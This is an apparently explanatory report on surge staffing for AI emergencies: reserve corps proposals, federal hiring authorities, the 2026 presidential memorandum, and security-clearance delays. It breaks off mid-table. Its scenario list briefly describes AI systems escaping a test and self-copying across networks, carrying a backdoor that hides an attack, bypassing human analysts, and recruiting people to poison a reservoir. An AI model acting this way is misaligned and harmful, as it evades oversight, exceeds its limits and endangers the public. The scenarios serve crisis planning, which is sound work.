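# Surge staffing and reserve talent pools for an AI crisis

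## What surge staffing means and what an AI crisis would demand

Surge staffing means adding many skilled people to a task at short notice for a short period. Armies do it when they call up reservists for a war, and health agencies do it when they send investigators to an epidemic. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether trained specialists could similarly join government offices, AI companies or research groups within days or weeks if an advanced AI system caused an emergency.

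*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues that the Institute for Law & AI produced with two other research organisations, argues that the US government would need outside AI specialists within days or weeks of a national security crisis. Even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. The report argues that permanent hiring would not close the gap, because hundreds of specialists at market salaries would cost more than federal budgets and pay ceilings allow, and the people with the most current knowledge work on the newest systems, mostly outside government. Nobody knows which kind of crisis will come, so the government may fill permanent posts for one kind and face another.

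Some of these emergencies are accidents or attacks. Other writers worry about crunch time, the short period just before or during the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), when decisions matter most and time is scarce. The post *Slowing AI* places it shortly before developers deploy the critical models, and treats the common claim that time is worth more then as still to be examined. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks the gap between AI that automates AI research and AI that nobody can control could last a year or less. Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, say they will turn their AI systems to safety work in that gap. None has committed to a figure for how much, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use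 AI to make AI safe'*, an interview recorded in October 2025. Companies could also add people in that gap, if the people arrive in time.

### Five ways to have people ready

Organisations can get people at short notice in five ways, which differ mainly in what anyone promises beforehand.

A reserve is made up of people with other jobs who train for a crisis and agree to serve when called. Activation is the formal call that moves them from ordinary work to crisis work, and reservists are obliged to answer it. O'Brien and colleagues want an AI reserve of this kind.

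A voluntary standby roster is weaker because the vetted people on it are usually free to refuse when an organiser asks them to deploy. (Vetting covers all the checks before a person may start, from security clearance to conflicts of interest.) The essay *Case for emergency response teams* proposed a group called ALERT, whose members would stay on call for a catastrophe and take part in war games or similar exercises once a year. It said that full-time waiting would keep the best candidates from too much of their other work. A later funding appeal, *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, records that several people took up the idea in turn and gave it up. Names had been comparatively easy to gather, but the next organiser still had to separate those who could drop everything from those who liked the idea in theory, and then get the committed ones to clear it with their bosses.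 The length of a roster is therefore poor evidence of how many people will come.

Under a retainer contract, a client pays an expert or firm in advance for the right to call on them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a version they call "zero-hour" arrangements.

Redeployment means moving an organisation's existing staff from one kind of work to another. These staff don't need to be recruited, and they already have passes and passwords. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay freed more people for security work and model monitoring, and helped the company repair more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei did not say how many people moved, so it is unclear what share of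 the repairs was due to the extra staff.

Open volunteering needs no list, because whoever wants to help turns up when an emergency begins. *Sentinel funding memo*, an appeal for a forecasting and emergency-response group, cites VaccinateCA as the model. VaccinateCA's volunteers told people where they could get a Covid vaccine, and the memo credits them with saving thousands of lives.

### Where the people would go

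Surge staff could go to AI companies, government or independent research groups. If hackers stole the weights of a company's unreleased model (the numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it), the company might need people to find the breach and protect what remained. An independent group that tests models might learn that a developer had finished a far stronger one, and have eight weeks to look for dangerous behaviour with only the staff it had hired for a lighter workload.

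O'Brien and colleagues give a detailed example for government. Regional grid operators in the United States share an AI system that defends the power network against cyberattack. Power flows begin to fluctuate without explanation, but the system reports no problems and no longer flags a kind of probe it used to catch. A week earlier, a foreign adversary known for its cyberweapons had invaded an American ally. The operators suspect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, but they find no malware. The system may be shielding the attackers if they leave it running, but switching it off would remove their shared view of the network during a possible attack. The specialists who join the federal task force search the logs, trace the model's supply chain and test the model for the trigger. They also write detection signatures so that other operators can check their own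 systems, and design manual overrides to keep the power on until a replacement is ready.

The report contains six more scenarios:

- A commercial model pieces together secret gaps in US satellite coverage from public sources.
- A military warning system raises threat levels on bad data and bypasses the human analysts who should confirm them.
- A cyber-espionage agent breaks out of a test and copies itself across networks.
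- Hackers publish the weights of a model with strong biological design skills.
- An attacker gets round a commercial model's safeguards and uses it to make a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic compound and tries to recruit people online to put it in a reservoir.

O'Brien and colleagues collected ideas from practitioners and kept those that seemed plausible within two to five years, were the federal government's responsibility, and gave AI specialists something substantial to do. The last criterion settles some of the conclusion in advance, because it excludes crises in which AI specialists could do little. The team assigns no probabilities to its examples and expects real emergencies to differ from them. The examples also differ in urgency. The satellite case may not need an overnight response, though every day of delay leaves the secret exposed.

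The same report identifies eight categories of people a government might call on and lists the categories each scenario requires. The last column below shows the number of categories required.

| Category of talent | Typical work | Scenarios that call for it (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Stress-testing models, finding weaknesses, immediate forensic analysis | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Methods to understand, control and secure AI systems | 6 |
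| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Studying what happens when several models interact; preventing collusion | 4 |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Watching computer use in real time, rollback and shutdown | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Protecting weights, removing backdoors and poisoned data | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing contaminated data and checking its origin | 4 |
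| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking security controls against official standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Blocking jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and malicious instructions | 0 |

The zero looks odd, given that the pathogen scenario begins with a jailbreak, so the lower counts deserve little weight. The highest counts are more convincing, because in any crisis somebody must first establish what the model can do and how it behaves. A planner who could prepare only one kind of specialist would do well to choose evaluators. Many crises would also need people who know both AI and a second field, such as biology or cybersecurity. Officials and experts the team interviewed called such people exceedingly rare, and specialists from two fields usually take far longer than a crisis lasts to develop a common technical language.

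### How long the window stays open

All of this depends on how many days are available. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline of possible legislation for frontier AI, gives the most concrete number now under discussion. One of its five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule is meant to slow automation, but it would also give people a fixed period to examine a finished model before it speeds up further AI development.

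Anthropic has adopted only 14 days so far, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this inadequate almost beyond words.

Even the longer wait would gain only limited time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates rest on modelling by the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. Gould and Bostock attribute the limited delay to developers continuing their research with the previous model, which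 is only slightly behind. Surge staff would therefore be working on one problem while the next was already developing. But each major new model would bring another waiting period, and staff who returned for a second one would already know the work.

### Counting useful days

A simple sum turns a window into a staffing question:

useful days = window − (call-up + vetting + ramp-up)

Call-up runs from the opening of the window to the person's arrival, so it includes any time officials take to recognise the emergency. Ramp-up runs from a newcomer's first day until they add more work than the team loses when experienced staff stop to teach them. A result of zero or less means the person is no help before the window closes.

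Ordinary federal hiring fails this test. The US Office of Personnel Management's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) gives an average of 101 days to fill a post in fiscal 2024 and sets a target of 80. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) splits the 101 days into 55 from the manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day. These averages cover all kinds of jobs, but technical posts are filled only slightly faster. FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* puts IT management at 94 days in fiscal 2023.

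A reservist who already holds a clearance might need 7 days to arrive and 14 to learn the work. Both figures are assumptions for illustration. The table applies the same 14 days of learning to everyone and adds a one-year window to match Cotra's upper guess for crunch time.

| Route (illustrative) | Days before useful | 14-day window | 60-day window | 90-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
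| Ordinary federal hire | 101 + 14 = 115 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Federal hire at the 80-day target | 80 + 14 = 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 271 |
| Hire who accepts an offer on day one | 46 + 14 = 60 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 305 |
| Cleared reservist | 7 + 14 = 21 | 0 | 39 | 69 | 344 |

In a window of 60 to 90 days, the reservist provides 39 to 69 useful days and the ordinary recruit provides none. Over a year, the reservist provides 344 useful days and the recruit 250. With that smaller relative advantage, a government might reasonably decide that faster hiring is the better investment. In a 14-day window, only people who already know the work can help, because reservists and recruits would spend the full two weeks learning it even if they arrived on the first day.

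Ramp-up time is the least certain figure in the calculation. If the work took 60 days to learn instead of 14, the reservist would contribute no useful days in the 60-day window and 23 in the 90-day one. If officials hesitated for ten days before raising the alarm, the 39 useful days would fall to 29. The risk of such a delay is a reason for a reserve to have "a clear trigger". A second copy of *Case for emergency response teams* shows that ALERT's planners included one in their list of what a reserve needs.

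Evidence from past surges can replace these assumptions if one asks the same four questions about each: who came, how fast they came, how soon they were useful, and what it cost to keep them ready. The answers need to be combined because the cost of a useful day of work depends on all of them. As an invented example, suppose a government spends $10,000 a year on each of 100 reservists, activates them once in ten years for a 60-day window, and sees half of them arrive. If each of those 50 people works 39 useful days, they supply 1,950 days of work. Ten years of readiness cost $10 million, or about $5,100 per useful day, excluding pay during the crisis.

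## Government plans for a reserve of AI experts

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that the US Congress set up, proposed a civilian technology reserve called the National Reserve Digital Corps in 2020 and again in its final report in 2021. According to the report's chapter *Technical Talent in Government*, members would work part-time for federal agencies as advisers, instructors or developers, for at least 38 days a year. That matches the traditional commitment of an American military reservist, one weekend a month and two weeks a year.

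The commission designed the corps for routine work rather than emergencies. Members would have sorted data, advised on purchases and taught staff about AI. Such work is still good preparation for a crisis, because someone who spends 38 days a year in an agency already knows its systems and its people. It also costs money in years without a crisis. The top base salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, was about $163,000 in 2025, so 38 days at that rate would cost about $24,000 per member. That is more than double the $10,000 assumed in the invented example above, though the agency would get 38 days of work for it.

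In 2021 Representatives Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly introduced a bill to create a similar corps. Congress did not pass it.

### A reserve designed for crises

In a 2025 Institute for Law & AI report, O'Brien and colleagues revived the idea for use in emergencies. Under their plan for a National AI Reserve Corps, a federal office would recruit specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits, arrange their clearances in advance and train them together.

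Members would serve as Special Government Employees, a legal status for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. They would face somewhat lighter conflict-of-interest rules, and their outside employers could keep paying them during government service, which the law generally forbids for other federal employees. If a crisis unexpectedly kept someone past 130 days, the status would last until the end of that 365-day period, so the limit would not force them to leave mid-crisis.

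The government could pay members at ordinary federal rates while they served, or Congress could allow a capped stipend or a higher pay scale. O'Brien and colleagues want employers to make up any shortfall. Members would also have job protection like that of military reservists. This might keep employers from dismissing members who served, but it would not make employers willing to let them go. A company whose own model was failing would want to keep its best people at work on the problem. One expert told the team that academics can struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times and with notice.

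Former officials also warned that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together or under federal command. The proposed remedy is a joint exercise, perhaps twice a year, in which reservists and agencies work through a simulated crisis, then review what happened. Organisers could hold them alongside major AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway.

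The report weighs four possible hosts:

- **The White House** has prestige that would attract recruits, but it has little operational machinery, and its priorities change with each administration.
- **The Department of Energy** has thousands of scientists and a role in protecting the power grid. Emergency response is not its main mission.
- **The Department of Homeland Security** has emergency powers and experience with surge staff. Several researchers at frontier AI companies told the team they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored.
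- **The National Institute of Standards and Technology** houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small team that understands the technology. The team already has a heavy workload and little experience of crises.

The researchers' reluctance to join a reserve run by Homeland Security should count heavily in the choice of host. Another host could borrow the department's crisis managers, but crisis managers could not replace specialists who had declined to join.

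### What existing law allows

Agencies already have several ways to bring in outside experts without a full competitive hiring process. O'Brien and colleagues consider three of them the most useful in a crisis.

| Authority | Who can serve | Time to hire | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year | Negotiable; the lending organisation may keep paying | Excludes companies and independent researchers |
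| Expert and consultant appointments | Anyone, including company staff | Possibly short, but each role needs an internal review | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year, unless the expert waives pay | No work that regular employees do, and no filling of staff shortages |
| Schedule A, for a "critical hiring need" | Broadly open | Typically weeks or months | The agency, on the ordinary federal scale | 30 days, with one extension of 30 more |

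Federal agencies could use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to borrow evaluators from nonprofits such as METR, which are likely to be eligible. All seven of the report's crisis scenarios require evaluators. Agencies could not use the Act to borrow anyone from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The lending organisation may also end an assignment at any time, so an agreement signed before a crisis does not guarantee that the person will be available during one.

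Agencies can use expert appointments to bring in company staff, but appointees may not duplicate the work of regular employees. As an agency's own AI team becomes more capable, outsiders may therefore lawfully do less alongside it. Agencies also have little practice in making these appointments on a large scale. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021.

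The Schedule A route looks most like an emergency power, but it runs out after 60 days in any 12-month period. An expert who started on the first day of the 90-day waiting period that Amodei suggests would have to leave 30 days before it ended.

Agencies would avoid much of the hiring delay if they made the appointments before a crisis. Both the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and the expert authority permit intermittent schedules, with no fixed days or hours, so an agency could hire and clear people now, leave them in their ordinary jobs and call them only when needed. The government could start a small reserve this way without a new law. It would still need an office to choose the members, money for clearances and exercises, and a way to keep agencies from calling the same person at once.

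O'Brien and colleagues also want Congress to create a single hiring authority for AI crises, so that officials would not lose time comparing the existing ones. OPM, the federal personnel agency, could probably create a version under Schedule A more quickly, but it generally cannot change pay limits that Congress has set.

As a fallback, an agency can keep experts on retainer through "zero-hour" contracts, billing only for the hours they work, and arrange their clearances and passes beforehand. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters. An agency could also sign framework contracts with several companies and order specialists from them as needed, though these contracts generally take months to set up. The fastest option may be to redirect cleared contractors who already work for the government, if their contracts allow it.

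Contractors are largely exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to federal employees. But joint drills with them are harder to organise, and contractors may not direct federal staff or make decisions for the government. For example, a contractor could search a grid operator's AI system for a backdoor, but a federal official would have to decide whether to switch the system off.

### The presidential order of June 2026

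On 5 June 2026, President Trump made a reserve of AI experts official policy. In section 5(b) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the director of OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve.

This is a weak instruction. OPM only had to begin, and a first planning meeting would arguably have been enough. By contrast, the memorandum's next paragraph requires defence and intelligence chiefs to "develop and implement" an AI curriculum by the same deadline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as "establishing" the reserve, which is more than the memorandum requires.

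Section 5(b) specifies who leads the work, requires members to come from outside government, and provides that they will support federal efforts on "AI national security issues, as needed". Trump left nearly everything else to officials, including the size of the reserve, pay, legal status, clearance level and whether members must serve when called. The purpose is also loosely defined. The reserve could handle emergencies, give routine advice or do both, because section 5(b) does not use the term "AI incident response", which the memorandum defines.

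OPM is not among the four hosts that O'Brien and colleagues considered. It has expertise in federal hiring law and runs the US Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for one or two years, but it does not normally manage emergencies. Its director must coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security and consult seven other senior officials and the relevant intelligence agencies. The order does not give any of these officials or agencies the power to activate the reserve. That may be the most serious omission, because any days officials spend working out who can activate the reserve add to the call-up time.

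Small Wars Journal (2026) called the concept "novel and untested". It is certainly untested, but the commission had proposed something similar six years earlier.

### Two months after the deadline

The first public sign of the reserve was a draft recruitment website that OPM briefly published on 1 December 2026. Wolfram (2026), in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, relays a report by The Washington Sun, which had obtained screenshots. An OPM spokesperson told the Sun that staff had published the draft in error and that it reflected the president's summer order.

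Under the draft, which OPM could still change, private-sector technologists would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances, and would probably become Special Government Employees. If applicants must already hold a clearance, OPM could assemble the reserve sooner but would exclude many people at AI companies who have never done classified work.

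A reserve that served only the Defense Department would also be narrower than the one in the memorandum. For example, the energy and homeland security departments would largely handle the power-grid emergency described earlier. The reported parts of the draft do not require members to respond when called, and without that requirement the new body would be a standby roster.

Officials told the Sun that volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. This is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it excludes the people who know a failing model best. If an OpenAI system caused the emergency, reservists from rival companies would examine it without those from OpenAI. OpenAI could still help the government directly, as the developer, but the government would then be relying on the company's account of its own failure, with competitors as the main check.

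OPM was still working on the detailed conflict-of-interest rules when the draft appeared, almost six months after Trump's order. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said of such arrangements in an interview with the Sun, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult." Unpaid advisers also have to follow strict rules.

Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists raised a different objection, telling the Sun that the government needs more than a "band aid" of temporary advisers. The administration has pushed thousands of full-time technology workers out of federal jobs, and more than a thousand people have left the government's main cybersecurity agency. Reservists depend on such staff to notice a problem, explain the systems and act on the reservists' advice. Losing them would probably lengthen ramp-up time for everyone who arrived later.

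President Trump has separately floated an "AI Force," which he compared to the Space Force. Few details about its mission or authority were available in September, when Graham (2026) reported on the proposal in *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*

### Money and legal footing

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the Strategic Reserve has no funding of its own and is not written into law. In ARI's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, Jacqueline Viteznik concludes that the reserve could not survive a change of administration. A president can easily cancel an earlier president's directive, as Trump did when he used the memorandum to cancel National Security Memorandum 25.

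The lack of money matters sooner than the lack of a law. The order applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations", and clearances and exercises cost money every year. OPM could use its existing budget to compile a list of names, but a list is the cheapest part of a reserve. The government would need a law to offer job protection, because a presidential memorandum cannot give reservists a general right to return to their private employers.

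ARI wants Congress to create a Cleared AI Talent Reserve through the annual defence bill, with its own funding and members who already hold clearances. It also proposes a special pay scale for AI specialists in national security, free of the usual federal caps. The House drafts of the bill for fiscal 2027, as they stood in June 2026, included neither. They contained four related provisions:

- Section 833 would require the department's civilian purchasing staff to maintain AI literacy.
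- Section 834 would make people in critical purchasing posts demonstrate their skills, rather than merely finish a course.
- Section 1106 would set up a pilot to bring the Tech Force into the department.
- Section 1108 would test faster recruitment in critical technologies, including AI.

These measures could give the Defense Department more people with an understanding of AI before an emergency, but none would give it the right to call up anyone from outside the department during one.

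The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, had suggested another model before Trump signed the memorandum. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) proposed a Tech Force Reserve whose members would work up to 130 days a year as Special Government Employees while staying in the private sector. Congress would authorise $100 million to cover pay and clearances for a pilot at the Defense Department. The defence secretary could start a smaller version immediately under existing law.

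At the General Schedule limit of $195,200 a year given in Mahmood's paper, a member who served the full 130 days, or half a working year, would cost roughly $98,000. At that cost, $100 million would pay for about 1,000 people before clearance costs. If members served only 20 days, the same money would cover several times as many, and clearances would take up a much larger share of the budget.

Pay is less of an obstacle to a reserve than to permanent hiring. Mahmood gives a median of more than $500,000 a year for software engineers in the AI industry. An engineer on that salary who served for 60 working days at the federal pay limit would lose about $70,000, and a willing employer could cover the difference. The commission concluded in 2021 that pay was not the biggest obstacle. It gave more weight to technologists' belief, often correct, that they could not do meaningful work with modern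 tools in government. The pay gap has probably become more important since then, as AI companies have raised salaries, but access to tools is especially important for a reserve, because specialists who spent the first week of a crisis waiting for computer access would contribute nothing in that time.

Like ALERT, the Tech Force has found it easier to attract interest than to place people. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month, according to Mahmood. Eleven months after its launch it had about 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Many of the 35,000 may have been unsuitable, and the programme never meant to hire most of them.

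### Britain and the European Union

The EU's closest counterpart is the scientific panel of independent experts under its AI Act. The panel can have up to 60 members, who advise the EU's AI Office and can formally alert it if they suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the Union. National authorities may also ask panel members to help enforce the law. Members must be independent of AI developers. This avoids the conflict-of-interest problem that OPM is still trying to solve, but it excludes current employees of frontier AI companies, who are the main targets of the American plans.

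In an emergency, Britain can convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which brings together outside scientists suited to the crisis. They advise ministers but do not join operational teams, so in an AI emergency they could help interpret what a model was doing while other people secured or repaired it. Britain's AI Security Institute could supply some of the people for that operational work, because its permanent staff already test advanced models.

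## Security clearances and other vetting delays

The American reserve plans depend on members who can read classified material soon after they arrive. Several of the emergencies described earlier would involve such material, such as intelligence about a foreign attacker or the workings of a military warning system. Specialists would need a Secret or Top Secret clearance, which ordinarily takes longer to get than the 60 to 90 days they might have.

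### How a clearance works

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a company with classified contracts, must sponsor them for work that needs one. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and drug use, and gives fingerprints. If a file is returned to the sponsor because of mistakes, correcting it takes an average of 12.5 days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials responsible for reforming federal vetting.

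Investigators then check records and interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours, employers and colleagues. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An adjudicator at DCSA or the hiring agency weighs the findings and decides whether the applicant is eligible.

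People with a Top Secret clearance may see only the Top Secret information they need for the task at hand. Agencies keep some intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), under separate controls, and access to it requires a further review. O'Brien and colleagues estimate in their Institute for Law & AI report that getting a Top Secret clearance with SCI access takes six months or more, and often close to a year.

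The slowest stage depends on who the applicant works for. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, reported DCSA's 2026 averages for defence contractors. Jones's *What DCSA Actually Does* gives the breakdown for high-risk federal posts, which include those needing Top Secret clearance.

| Type of case | Initiation (days) | Investigation (days) | Adjudication (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
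| Contractor, Top Secret, 2026 | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Contractor, Secret, 2026 | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| High-risk federal post, July–September 2025 | 12 | 168 | 40 | 220 |

The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the federal figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. Still, extra investigators alone would not fix the delay for contractors, because they spend more than half their wait in adjudication. The delay matters for the "zero-hour" contracts that O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

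### Processing times and the reform

Across the government, Top Secret-level cases took an average of 148 days and Secret-level cases 85 days from January to March 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Six months earlier, the averages were 220 and 109 days. The council's targets are 75 and 40 days, but it expected little change in the following quarter. Even if a Top Secret-level case met the 75-day target, someone who applied on the first day of a 90-day window would have 15 days left, fewer than the 21 assumed earlier for arriving and learning the work.

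These averages also exclude the slowest tenth of cases, which may well include AI experts with relatives abroad or complicated shareholdings. The council now counts every case when it measures investigations alone, and on that basis Top Secret-level investigations averaged 82 days in April–June 2026 instead of 67. Contractors' figures have changed in the same way. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret on the older measure, so the 243 days in the table does not prove that waits have grown.

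Older data are less reliable. GAO found that 86% of the fiscal 2024 timeliness data it checked were inaccurate, mostly because of one faulty calculation method, and that official reports for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Agencies said they had corrected the method from fiscal 2025, so the error should not account for the recent fall in wait times.

The improvement may not last. DCSA's backlog fell from 259,000 investigations in late fiscal 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the latest figure above 152,000. Both documents attribute the rise to new requests and to follow-up work on people who already hold clearances. In September, CISA, the government's main cybersecurity agency, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250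 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

Trusted Workforce 2.0, the reform meant to end these delays, began in 2018. It reduces five levels of investigation to three and replaces periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking records for signs of trouble. DCSA stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies now use software to decide simpler cases. But GAO director Alissa Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that officials have moved the completion date from the end of fiscal 2026 to the end of fiscal 2028, partly because of a computer system that the Defense Department first expected to finish in 2019. The department spent $2.4 billion through 2024 on that system and the ones it is meant to replace, and expects to spend $2.2 billion more by 2031.

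DCSA also wants to use AI to speed up the checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human. Investigations that finished that spring took 82 days on average, so a whole case cannot yet normally be completed in hours.

### Why AI experts are harder to clear

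Non-citizens cannot hold a clearance, although agencies can sometimes give them limited access to particular information. The closest official figure on how many people this excludes covers new graduates. Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-relevant doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), which uses a broad definition that includes fields such as chemical engineering. Some graduates leave the country, but the Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) cites research showing that at least 65% of each year's international science and engineering PhD graduates since 2000 have stayed. If 65% of the non-citizens and all of the Americans stayed, people who were non-citizens at graduation would make up about 48% of those who remained. Some become citizens later, so the share among experienced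 researchers is probably lower.

Other figures are less useful for this purpose. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China. Any who have become American citizens could apply for a clearance, though foreign ties might lengthen the investigation. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that people on H-1B visas make up 4.3% of the American AI workforce, but that figure excludes green-card holders and people on other visas.

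Drug use is a less absolute barrier. Adjudicators often reject applicants who used illegal drugs within the past 365 days, including marijuana, which is illegal under federal law even in states that allow it. Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues, without giving numbers, that the rule disqualifies or discourages useful people, especially around Silicon Valley, where recreational use is more common. Some agencies overlook use from several years ago, while others tolerate almost none. O'Brien and colleagues suggest shorter look-back periods and a standard waiver for experts with essential skills, though the law forbids waivers for addicts and current users. Early recruitment would also help, because a candidate with a year's notice can stop using drugs before applying.

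Many specialists also own shares, or rights to future shares, in the companies whose systems might fail. Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their outside employer. This rule also applies to Special Government Employees, the status proposed for reservists. Even shares an employee has not yet fully earned can create a conflict. Few people would sell their holdings for a few weeks of service, and some would worry about restrictions that last long after they leave. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on there. MIT's lawyers read this rule more strictly and tell returning staff to stay out of such matters altogether.

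Agencies can waive some conflicts of interest or keep people out of certain decisions, but they usually judge each case on its facts. An agency cannot finish that review before a crisis because it doesn't yet know which company's model will fail. It could, however, record reservists' financial holdings in advance and prepare a list, for each major AI company, of who would be eligible to work on a crisis involving that company.

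### Ways to shorten the wait

An interim clearance lets someone start work after an initial review, while the investigation continues. Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that this can save several months, and one said the Defense Department had recently begun issuing interim clearances within days or weeks. However, some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

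About 80% of people going through federal vetting can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The preliminary decision that lets them start took about 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 days for moderate-risk posts in April–June 2026. These numbers are tentative because only about half of agencies had recently supplied data. Starting early does little to help an AI specialist who still cannot open the classified logs.

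Full clearances can move much faster when leaders insist, and no law sets a minimum time. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that political appointees needed for crisis work have sometimes received theirs within weeks or even days. It also cites *Unit X*, Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff's 2024 book about the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which describes waits shrinking from months to days when staff knew that an agency head or the White House cared about the case. This evidence is anecdotal and covers few people, but an AI reserve would be small too. Five hundred candidates would equal about 0.4% of DCSA's backlog of 121,000, so moving them to the front would barely delay anyone else. Keeping up the pace is harder, since understaffed offices struggle to treat cases as urgent for months on end.

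Faster checks carry a security risk. An emergency call for outside experts would give foreign spies an obvious opportunity, and investigators who skip or postpone interviews may miss ties that no database records. Denying someone clearance later will not recover model weights they have already copied. Continuous vetting is supposed to catch problems after people start work, but it is under strain. Alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in spring 2025, according to Czyz. Follow-up cases tripled in spring 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors have told DCSA some people with unresolved cases are still working in trusted positions. A sensible compromise would be to give quickly vetted experts access only to what their task requires and prevent them from downloading weights.

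Agencies should also be able to accept each other's clearances. Transferring a clearance takes up to two days within the Defense Department but can take weeks or months between agencies, even when the new job needs the same clearance or a lower one. In a 2024 survey, 22 of 31 agencies complained of poor-quality and incomplete information, according to MeriTalk. In July 2026 GAO was still waiting for improvements to the IT systems that agencies use for these decisions. A reserve that might serve several departments should therefore get each of them to accept its members in advance.

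Some work needs no clearance. If hackers published a model's weights, for example, outside researchers could test the model without seeing secret intelligence. Cleared officials could keep the classified evidence and send specific technical questions to a second, unclassified team, which non-citizens could join. This would work less well for the grid emergency, where responders might need intelligence about the attacker to identify a backdoor's trigger. Test results could also become sensitive, for example if they showed how to make a pathogen.

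### Access inside AI companies

AI companies decide who may access their model weights and internal code, and a federal clearance does not entitle its holder to that access. Their decisions can differ sharply from the government's. O'Brien and colleagues point out that experts whom drug rules could exclude already handle sensitive information for their employers. A company can likewise trust a non-citizen with work that the government could not show that person if it were classified.

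A company might also refuse to admit an engineer whose honesty it doesn't doubt, because the engineer works for a competitor. To reduce this problem, companies and the government could agree on confidentiality terms before a crisis. A company could also let outsiders test a model on the company's computers without giving them the weights.

### What advance clearance buys

The table below adds different vetting times to the earlier assumptions of 7 days for arrival and 14 days for learning the work. The one-week expedited clearance is also an assumption, based on the anecdotes above.

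| Vetting route | Vetting days | Useful days in a 60-day window | In a 90-day window | In a 365-day window |
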